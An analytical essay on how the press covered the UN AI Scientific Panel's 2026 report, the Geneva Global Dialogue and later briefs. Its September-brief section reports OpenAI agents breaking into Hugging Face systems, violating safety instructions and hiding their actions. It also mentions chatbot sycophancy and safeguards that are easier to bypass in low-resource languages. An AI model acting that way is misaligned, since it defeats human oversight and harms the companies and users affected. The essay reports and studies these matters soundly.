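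In that release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users." Reuters put the warning in its first sentence and attributed it to the whole Panel. The version in India's Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), kept the warning in the headline. The version in Israel's Jerusalem Post has the page title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which misstates the warning, though the headline above the article is about AI outpacing science and policy.

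The technology press emphasised different points. Moon's headline was about policymakers, while Shein's article for the site eWeek, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026), made Bengio's warning its main point. Shein called the warning a finding of the report and dated the report to 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened. The news agency dpa-AFX used Ressa's words in its headline, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026), but the article's opening sentence closely matches that of the UN's own story, *‘The science is here’*, on UN News.

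Xinhua, China's state news agency, was more restrained. Its article, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), has a neutral headline and relies heavily on the press release. It includes Bengio's full warning about catastrophic harm but shortens Ressa's to "The risks ... are too high," cutting her references to societies, security and "our species." An editor may simply have wanted a shorter quotation.

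Other outlets led with the speed of AI or with inequality. *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026), in the United Arab Emirates newspaper The National, emphasized speed. Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) combined control and inequality. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) opened with governments falling behind, gave much of its space to the Global South, and was one of the few to report that the co-chairs would not recommend policies. In Pakistan, The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) said the Panel had "proposed" a shared framework for developing AI responsibly, although the co-chairs had spent much of the morning explaining that they were not proposing one. Media Rights Agenda,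 which campaigns for press freedom, led with the conditions for benefiting from AI.

Nobody seems to have published a count of articles about the report. A dozen headlines can't show how widely newspapers covered it, how prominently the largest ones featured it, or whether coverage of AI risk rose above its usual level. They do show what the coverage was about. The Associated Press story on the February vote explained the American objection but none of the dangers of AI. The Reuters story in July named loss of control, deception, cyberattacks and biological threats, and did not mention American opposition. This fits the German climate data, in which IPCC releases led journalists to write about climate change itself more than COPs did.

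Several newspapers put catastrophic risk in their headlines because a co-chair had described it in a quotable sentence, as Guterres had done for the IPCC in 2021. The Panel can write a balanced report and still make news about AI risk, as long as someone gives reporters a sentence to quote. But readers may mistake one scientist's warning for a finding agreed by all 40 members.

### What else happened that day

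The report competed with other AI news for attention. Al Jazeera's reporter, Gabriel Elizondo, reminded the co-chairs that the US government had taken away Mythos and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and had "just reinstated" them the night before. He called this one of the most pressing issues in AI. Government decisions like these have immediate effects on companies and users, which makes them easier to report than a review of research.

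The two stories could also have helped each other. The report has a section on Mythos and its ability to find software flaws, and Ressa pointed Elizondo to it. If the co-chairs had opened with that section, reporters could have cited the Panel to explain why a government might want to withdraw such a model. But the members finished the report before they could know what would be in the news on 1 July, and their rules kept them from judging the American decision.

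The Panel faced some competition for attention from within the UN. On the same day, the UN's digital technology agency and a group of political and business leaders announced the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Reuters added the news to the end of its story on the Panel, as The Jerusalem Post's version shows, and a reader could easily have confused the two bodies.

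Language may have limited coverage too. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A reporter in Cairo or Mexico City could write a first story from the summary, but would have needed English or French to find a local angle in the full text.

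### How fast the numbers aged

Ressa told reporters that the figures ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago." One of them, the best score on a test of advanced mathematics called FrontierMath, had risen from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent by the spring of 2026. By September it was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The share of problems that the best model failed to solve had therefore halved, from 12 percent to 6. The Panel warned that once a test is almost solved, its score stops showing how much better the models are getting.

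If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3 times in a year, and if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. A figure from May 2026 could therefore be too low by a factor of three to eight when the next annual report comes out in May 2027, whereas an IPCC estimate of past warming barely changes in a year.

New numbers give editors a reason to cover each report, but between reports, journalists can get more current figures from company announcements or research groups that update their data monthly. The Panel's warnings go out of date much more slowly. If researchers still have no reliable way to control autonomous systems in 2027, the Panel will have to repeat its most important finding about AI risk, and reporters may decide they have already written that story.

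### A dispute over the definition of AI

Two weeks after the launch, Eryk Salvaggio criticized the report on the website Tech Policy Press in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He objected that its definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who build them. He compared it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea of design, and the Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will overlook human responsibility. He also argues that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for AI companies because they make the products sound very powerful.

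His reading of the definition is accurate. The passage doesn't mention developers, and it describes training data as "experience," as if a system had lived through something. The section on flattery uses similar language. Its statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations could make a reader forget that a company trained them and profits when people keep talking.

But the rest of the report does cover developers' role. According to one section, private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and the private sector produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Another section is headed "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable." Salvaggio himself quotes a sentence that attributes harm primarily to design and deployment decisions, but he treats it as an exception. At the launch, Bengio also said that the technology "is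 not some God-given thing" and that people could change the rules under which companies develop it. The definition is a flaw in a document that governments may copy from, but it is weak evidence that the Panel wanted to excuse the companies.

The point about advertising matters more for public attention, because a headline about catastrophic harm can make AI sound impressive while leaving readers unaware of who is responsible or what could be done. The Panel's refusal to make recommendations makes this worse, since a warning without a demand gives the companies nothing specific to answer.

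## July 2026: the first Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel released its report. They spent most of the meeting on economic development, access to technology and human rights, and probably less than a tenth of it on severe AI risk. They had nothing to decide. Some coverage treated the meeting as part of AI for Good, an older and better-known summit that began on the Dialogue's second day.

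### Two days at Palexpo

The opening ceremony at the Palexpo convention center began with a ten-minute performance by the composer Gadi Sassoon with AI agents and robotics, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. António Guterres then drew three warnings from the Panel's report, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it, and false claims that are as persuasive as true ones. He called for common safety standards for the most advanced systems, but spent about three times as many words on children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system children can access, prevent sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help.

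Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. "Let us call them what they are: killer robots," he said. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, lists a UN News story with "killer robots" in its headline. So a speaker can get military AI into the news even though it is outside the Dialogue's remit.

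The Panel's co-chairs presented their report next. Yoshua Bengio said there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions. Speaking for himself, he called the present path "seriously dangerous" and said governments and the public needed to "wake up." Maria Ressa described three cases. A machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, had turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot. These cases were easier to turn into news stories than the test scores she had given reporters on 1 July, though only the software flaw points toward large-scale harm.

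Ministers and other heads of delegation began their statements that morning and finished them on Tuesday afternoon. Four thematic discussions took place in between, two at a time. Richardson, a participant, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that late on the second day several leaders, including the President of Ireland, warned that the top AI companies were moving toward systems that improve themselves with less and less human control. A head of state warning about loss of control should interest an editor, but by then the meeting was nearly over.

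### Who came

The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other accounts give higher numbers, such as the more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The higher participant count may include people who registered but didn't attend, since the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the opening session that more than 4,000 had registered. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part together, but about 30 of them seem to have sent nobody.

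The most powerful countries did not send their leaders. The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe the US presence as "working level." China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on AI divides and invited countries to a conference in Shanghai later that month, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Roberto Viola, a senior civil servant, delivered the European Union's statement. Germany sent its digital minister, and the presidents of Estonia and Iceland spoke.

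Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, and Google sent its head of research, Yossi Matias. Smith said that governance had fallen behind AI and that this increased the risk of harm. But the figures he gave were about unequal use, with 27 percent of people using AI in the Global North and 15 percent in the Global South. The published accounts do not mention the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though all three companies had sent executives to the G7 summit three weeks earlier.

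### How much time went to severe risk

The table adds up the scheduled times in the United Nations program. It counts parallel sessions separately, so the total of about 20 hours is more than any one person could have attended.

| Part of the program | Scheduled time |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 h 40 min |
| Presentation of the Panel's report | 1 h |
| Statements by governments | 3 h 30 min |
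| Statements by companies, researchers and civil society | 1 h |
| Discussion of AI's opportunities and implications | 2 h |
| Discussion of AI divides, capacity and access | 2 h |
| Discussion of safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 3 h |
| Discussion of human rights and human oversight | 3 h |
| Existing initiatives and the way forward | 3 h |

The safety discussion had about 15 percent of the time. Its official subtitle was "interoperability and compatibility of approaches," and much of it concerned how countries could recognize each other's rules and tests. According to the United Nations transcript, one speaker asked for common terms and incident reports, and pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. These are real safety problems, but few involve catastrophic harm.

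Nobody has published a count of the minutes spent on each subject. If severe harm took up a third of the safety discussion and a third of the Panel's hour, which is probably a generous estimate, it got 1 hour and 20 minutes, or 7 percent of the total time. Capacity and digital divides had their own two-hour discussion and also featured heavily in the governments' statements. EJIL: Talk! found that access to technology was the only recurring theme in those statements that might lead to commitments. If capacity and digital divides took up half the time given to the statements, they got nearly three times as long as severe harm.

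Child safety had no session of its own, but speakers raised it in the opening speeches and in the discussion of human rights. That discussion ran at the same time as the one on safety, from nine until noon on Tuesday. A newspaper's only reporter in Geneva could attend just one of them and watch the other online later.

### The argument over a broad agenda

Critics thought the agenda missed the main source of danger. On the opening day, PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argued that the United States and China produce most of the world's leading AI and neither seems willing to open its laboratories to international oversight. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objected that participants had said little about AI in warfare or domestic surveillance. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the national statements about where governments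 could work to keep AI from threatening peace or security.

A broad agenda can also change what people mean by risk. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes participants meeting to discuss "the risks emerging from the widening technological gap" between countries. Lacking advanced chips is a serious problem for a poor country, but Bengio was warning about something else. Someone could read a story about AI risk at the UN and learn only about a shortage of computing power.

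Governments had wanted this emphasis on capacity-building. Before the meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's press release for the opening, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

Many governments would arguably not have come to a meeting about frontier AI alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the countries behind the Dialogue valued it because the UN is the one place where every state can take part. The Bletchley summit, which was mostly about severe risk, involved far fewer countries. At a discussion that Brookings helped organize in late July, several participants said the Panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond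 capacity-building to safety and security. Delegates who came to Geneva to ask for computing power also heard that scientists can't yet guarantee control of the most capable systems.

This is a good argument about diplomacy but a weaker one about public attention, because a warning that ministers hear in the hall may not reach the public at home. The need for a broad agenda also doesn't explain why the only discussion of safety was held at the same time as another session. The organizers could have put it in the main hall on the first morning, when most reporters were likely to be there, without dropping any other subject.

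Two stories by Xinhua, China's state news agency, show how much the subject of a UN meeting can affect its coverage. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) covered the Dialogue, focusing on inclusion, child safety and sexual deepfakes, and did not mention loss of control. On 23 September, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) opened with growing risks and reported warnings about catastrophic misuse, biological weapons and loss of control. The speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

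Timing could also explain the difference in coverage. Several AI executives had called for slower development in the weeks before the Security Council met, and Xinhua might have given their warnings more space at any meeting. But Bengio spoke at both events, and Xinhua reported his warnings only from the one with a narrow subject.

### The summary, nine weeks later

The Dialogue's only formal product was a summary by its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed going further, with six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. It warned against reducing the first Dialogue to "two days of scripted national statements."

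The 18-page summary came out on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw governments and other participants beginning to agree:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
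- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

The word "risks" appears once, in the first area, with no indication of which risks are meant. None of the four areas mentions loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs for stronger language. Their requests included a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

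Governments still disagreed about what AI governance should cover and which institutions should run it. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statements by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based AI governance on human rights law, while those by Japan, Turkey and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. Uruguay delivered both its own statement and the developing countries' statement. Calling the UN "a distinctive convening platform" gives it no authority, so a government that prefers another forum can accept the wording.

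The delay made the summary less newsworthy, but its contents probably mattered more. Reporters can write about a COP's adopted text within hours of the meeting's end, while readers still remember the dispute. To cover the Geneva summary, they would have had to return to a two-day meeting nine weeks later. CADE, which follows the process closely, used the word "finally" in its headline. A late document can still make news if it contains something new, but this one summarized speeches people could already watch online. Even if the co-chairs had published the same four points on 8 July, they might have added only a paragraph to stories about the meeting.

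The summary also came out too early to be part of a much bigger story. About a week later, the executives' calls for a slower pace put loss of control in the news. Finlay (2026) tried to connect the two in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a Fortune article written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. They wanted developers to release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. Reporters had asked the Panel for a demand of this kind in July, and it would have made a better headline than any of the four areas of agreement. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora published it as their own opinion, eleven weeks after Geneva.

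### Coverage beside AI for Good

ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, gave journalists plenty of notice by sending them the dates, place and main speakers in June. The day before the opening, UN News ran a preview, which Global Issues republished (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The phrase "catastrophic harm" in the headline came from Bengio's quotation of 1 July, but the picture showed a doctor at a computer in Mozambique, on a mission to review cancer care. The South African technology site IT-Online reproduced the opening press release almost word for word. Such stories spread the UN's message with little effort, but they do not show that an editor thought the event was worth assigning a reporter to.

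At the first press stakeout, transcribed in United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), the Swiss news agency's reporter asked the first question, which was when the UN's proposed AI fund would start and how much money it would have. Tammsaar called the risks of AI "very real" but said that managing them should not stop innovation. He described his teenage daughter doing her homework with an AI agent, which left him "a little bit frightened."

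Xinhua covered the Dialogue without mentioning AI for Good. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) came out two days after the Dialogue ended. It put the host event, AI for Good, first in the headline and said in its description that the summit had set a visitor record. Euronews tagged the story "Robot" and mentioned the Dialogue only in the words "as countries debate global governance." The environmental news service IISD reported both meetings and a UN forum on the information society as parts of one "Geneva Digital Week." The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the Dialogue under the headline *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

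Sharing a week with AI for Good probably increased coverage of the Dialogue but reduced the share of that coverage about risk. Robots are easier to film than ministers reading statements, and a broadcaster that sends a crew to film the robots may add a sentence about a Dialogue it might otherwise have ignored. But that sentence is unlikely to explain why anyone fears losing control of AI, and the footage would look like a technology fair. The Dialogue's organizers had also chosen to open with robotics.

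The total amount of coverage is unclear, because nobody seems to have compared the number of stories about AI risk that week with the usual number. Other news was also competing for space. On the day of the AI for Good story, the trending topics on the Euronews site included the attack on Iran, the war in Ukraine, the World Cup and a heat wave.

### A summer of AI summits

The Dialogue was one of several large meetings on AI held within about six weeks. Most of the details in the table come from Tanner and colleagues.

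| Meeting | Date and place | What it offered reporters |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit | 15–17 June, Évian | Leaders' lunch with AI executives; declaration on protecting children online |
| Pax Silica summit | 25–26 June, Washington | Statement on AI opportunity by the United States and 34 other countries |
| The Dialogue | 6–7 July, Geneva | The Panel's report, speeches and a later summary |
| AI for Good | 7–10 July, Geneva | Technology displays; first meeting of a commission of leaders and executives |
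| World AI Conference | 17–20 July, Shanghai | More than 300 planned product launches; 29 countries signed up to a new AI organization |

These meetings compete for attendees. The executives went to Évian. Washington put its diplomatic effort into its own summit, then sent an adviser to Geneva ten days later. China's ambassador used his speech at the Dialogue to promote the Shanghai meeting. President Xi Jinping presented China there as the leader of a new global AI order, according to a Reuters headline that Tanner and colleagues cite. A newspaper that could afford to cover only one of these meetings had good reasons to skip Geneva.

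Together, though, the meetings may keep AI governance in the news for longer than any one of them could. A reporter who covered Évian already knew the issues by Geneva, and analysts had a reason to write about all of the meetings. At the Brookings discussion, participants noticed that concerns about the same risks, including biological threats, cyberattacks and lost jobs, were beginning to come up in different forums. They partly credited the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report.

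But AI risk was not the season's main story. Tanner and colleagues put the rivalry between the United States and China in their title, and most of the meetings were about growth, trade or access. Unless leaders spend more of their time on severe risk, more AI summits could reduce attention to it, as the early G7 and G8 summits reduced climate coverage in Germany.

### Geneva and a typical COP

Measured against the five conditions for coverage, Geneva did much worse than a COP.

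| Condition | The Dialogue in Geneva | A typical COP |
|---|---|---|
| A date known in advance | Yes, with the month and city known ten months ahead | Yes |
| A decision at stake | No, only a summary by the co-chairs | Yes, texts that governments negotiate and adopt |
| Leaders in open disagreement | Very little | Usually |
| Campaigners who stage their own activity | Little beyond submissions and side events | Marches outside, briefings inside |
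| Findings that fit a headline | Yes, but five days old | Seldom from the conference itself |

Speakers in Geneva played down a dispute that had made headlines when American officials were blunter. In February, the United States had accused the UN of exceeding its mandate. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered in her opening speech that "anyone who's questioning" the mandate could find it in the UN Charter, but she didn't name the United States. Strickland's speech, on the benefits of adoption, contained no sharp reply for reporters to quote.

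Campaign groups took part mostly as guests. They spoke in the sessions, sent written proposals and could attend 24 side events. This gave them more access than marchers outside a COP usually get, but there was less to photograph. The accounts of the meeting mention no protest. Campaigners may have thought a protest unnecessary because they were already inside. There was also nothing specific to protest against, because governments had no text to adopt.

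Because the Panel released its report early, delegates had time to read it and the press had two occasions to cover it. But by 6 July, the warning about catastrophic harm was no longer new. If the Panel had published that morning, its findings could have appeared in the same stories as Guterres's speech and the ministers' replies, though the debate would have been less informed.

A decision would probably have made more difference than any other condition that the Geneva meeting failed to meet. Even a non-binding text on common safety tests would have given the United States and China a reason to send more senior officials and argue in public.

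## September to December 2026: briefs between the yearly reports and a dispute over independence

The Panel published its first thematic brief on Monday 21 September 2026, at the start of the week when world leaders meet in New York for the General Assembly. The brief examined an accident from that summer and warned mainly about loss of control, a subject that had taken up only a small part of the July report. A second brief, in November, covered how countries can build their own AI capacity. Between the two briefs, a British newspaper questioned the independence of the Panel's members.

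### What the Panel concluded from the accident

Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's web page introducing the brief, the Panel used disclosures from both companies, an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. The Panel did not conduct its own investigation of the breach.

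The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel was more worried about training methods, which can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory."

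By the brief's definition, people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The word "reliably" matters because people did stop this incident. The Panel argued that this did not guarantee they could stop more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and harder to monitor.

In its brief, the Panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The July report's main chapters had not discussed human extinction, but in the brief the Panel wrote that some experts consider extinction or the marginalization of humans plausible, while others dismiss both as highly unlikely (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

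As in July, the Panel made no recommendations. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It also observed that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is formally a finding, but it strongly suggests that someone should collect the incidents in one place.

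### An accident and a gathering

The breach fits the definition of a focusing event quite well. It was sudden, it harmed a named company, and readers needed little technical knowledge to find it alarming. But it was no longer news by the third week of September. Reporters had covered it in July and again in late August, when OpenAI released a fuller account. Infosecurity Magazine covered that account on 27 August (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

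Leaders' week is a scheduled event with a large press corps and too many subjects to cover. The brief gave those reporters a reason to return to the breach, which also made the UN document easier to present as a story. The Panel clearly planned it this way. It published an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have the text that week, and its press release offered interviews with members. Two days later, Bengio spoke to the Security Council at the same meeting as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had a new UN assessment of an accident at one of those companies.

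The Panel worked quickly for a body of 40 people. It published less than four weeks after the news of OpenAI's fuller account, and the IPCC could not have approved an outline in that time. The press release shows a sign of hurry, repeating a sentence in a quotation from the panel member Qinghua Lu. That slip is harmless, but a wrong figure would have done more damage, and Tony Oweke had warned that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report.

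The brief's effect on public attention is hard to measure because AI danger was already in the news. On 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, according to AFPBB News' *AIは「人類の存亡に関わる脅威」 国連人権トップ警告、即座の行動要求* (2026). Employees of leading AI companies had resigned with similar warnings. On 16 September, AFP published an interview with Bengio, which Digital Journal ran in Canada as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The four weeks before the brief are therefore a very high baseline for measuring its effect. A small rise in coverage on 21 September could mean that the brief failed, or that newspapers were already printing about as much on the subject as they could.

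The Panel can't count on repeating this. It doesn't control when accidents happen, and it can only assess those that companies disclose or outsiders discover. The timing was also unusually good. If the breach had come to light in October, the Panel would have had to either publish promptly in a quieter month or hold the brief for the Dialogue in May. Publishing promptly would probably be better, since a seven-month-old accident would need a lot of explaining.

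### How the headlines changed

Outlets in China and Pakistan had stories online before 9 a.m. in New York on the day of release, about as fast as in July, when the first stories also appeared in the morning. Without a count of articles, it isn't possible to say which document got more coverage, but two outlets and the UN's own news service covered both, so a small comparison is possible. Their September stories are Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) and a UN News article carried by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

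| Outlet | What the July headline was about | What the September headline was about |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua (China) | The release of a report on AI governance | Safeguards for AI agents unraveling |
| The News International (Pakistan) | AI growth worsening global inequality | AI safety "unravelling" |
| UN News | "The science is here" | A call for stronger safeguards |

None of the three July headlines mentioned a danger from AI systems themselves, but all three September headlines did, at least by implication. A document on one subject gives editors less choice about what to lead with. The July report touched on jobs, language, children and computing power, so The News International could reasonably lead with inequality, while the September brief was entirely about loss of control.

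The word "unravelling" came from the press release, where the first paragraph of findings ends with "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The left-leaning US news site Common Dreams also used it, in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026). In July, several newspapers had attributed Bengio's own phrase about catastrophic harm to the whole Panel. This time, the wording was in the text of the release rather than in a quotation from one scientist, so attributing it to the Panel was accurate.

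Some news outlets reported that the Panel was calling for action, although it avoids recommendations so that governments can't dismiss its findings as politics. The UN's own news service wrote that the Panel "calls for" stronger safeguards. 100.7 WFLA's *UN Panel Urges Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Evolve* (2026), which was tagged "ai-assisted" on the Florida talk radio station's website, went a little further and reported that the experts urged international cooperation and new governance measures. In China, the headline of Sina's *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026) said that countries should control AI agents without waiting until the risks are fully understood. Such headlines are understandable, since the press release quoted Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." The coverage gives the Panel some of the publicity that a recommendation would bring,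 along with some of the political risk.

### "Unravelling" and "apocalyptic"

A day later, other headlines seemed to contradict these stories. At an event on 21 September, Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful." AFP's story ran in Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News and Uganda's New Vision under the same headline, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

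Barral was answering people who had recently left AI companies. One of them, formerly at Anthropic, had said AI developers believe the technology will cause human extinction before 2030. Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, retold AFP's story in China's Global Times under a headline in which UN experts refute AI "doomsday" talk. Chen added that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. The co-chairs' remarks in the same article are milder than the headline. Maria Ressa objected to treating AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can reasonably infer from the evidence, and said experts still disagree about the inferences.

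The two sets of headlines are compatible. Safeguards can be failing even if there is little evidence for a prediction of extinction by 2030, and the brief takes roughly that position. But a reader who saw one headline on Monday and the other on Tuesday could easily conclude that the UN's experts had changed their minds. The Panel has a procedure for recording disagreement in its reports, but it can do little about its 40 members giving interviews in the same week, and some of them work for companies that build AI systems.

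The second story probably drew more attention by giving AFP something new to send to newspapers that might have ignored the brief. Whether it drew attention to AI risk is less clear, because many readers will have concluded that the experts think other people worry too much.

### Who did it, the agents or the company?

The longest criticism of the brief came from Sweden-based researchers, including Virginia Dignum, who had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Tucker and colleagues argue that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, which the Panel described as a failure of the model. They ask why the Panel chose this incident first and why it presented the problem as specific to agents. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, take away the legitimate options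 and enforce few rules.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The Panel explains in the brief that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behavior, and that this behavior results from "deliberate corporate choices." Yet elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit their group, which the agents described in their messages as a "sacrifice." Tucker and colleagues think such messages only reflect what text is plausible given the training data and the context, and shouldn't be used to infer motives.

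Eryk Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the July report, and it has more force here because the disclaimer and the later wording conflict. The larger claim is harder to accept. The Panel did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and a company can be negligent while its agents are also misaligned. If researchers set aside misalignment because the law already covers negligence, they won't learn whether better security would be enough.

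The critics prefer liability as a remedy, and they think the existing grounds for it are sufficient without any contested claim about catastrophe. The brief also discusses liability, but adds that applying it to advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. The critics' version may be the better story for the press. The Common Dreams headline, which begins "After OpenAI Cyberattack," names a culprit, and readers know what to think about a company that breaks into another company, whereas an agent with a misaligned goal needs a longer explanation.

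### The brief on capacity

The second brief covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI. Its main finding, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary of 20 November, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that there is more than one pathway. A country doesn't have to develop frontier models. Applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, and countries can share computing power or build their own language resources. The Panel also argued that the number of chips, models and trained people is an incomplete measure of a country's capacity, because the country also needs relevant data and institutions that can evaluate AI systems.

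This brief seems to have met none of the five conditions for coverage. No accident had made capacity urgent, and the UN's big meeting that week was the climate COP in Antalya. The brief's message that "there is more than one pathway" is sensible advice for a ministry but would not work as a headline.

The Panel reported that people can bypass an AI system's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital data. A newspaper whose readers speak one of those languages could have made this a story about risk, because a chatbot with good safeguards in English may have weaker ones in their language. The finding is in the middle of a document about development, as were several of July's warnings.

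Two briefs are too few to show how the Panel divides its effort, but an equal split would give loss of control a much larger share than it had in July. The split also makes political sense, since governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the Dialogue. A Panel that published only on accidents would probably get more press but lose support among the developing countries that made up much of its majority in February.

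The Panel divided its effort evenly between the two briefs, but the September one drew more attention, which is good for public awareness of AI risk. A reader who follows the UN only through headlines would have seen the September brief mentioned several times and might never have heard of the November one. Separate briefs let the Panel serve both audiences, whereas the yearly report makes newspaper editors choose between them.

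### The dispute over independence

On 25 September, four days after the first brief, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the "supposedly independent" Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is awkward for a panel that is called independent, but a conflict of interest is a reason to check the Panel's judgments and does not prove them wrong.

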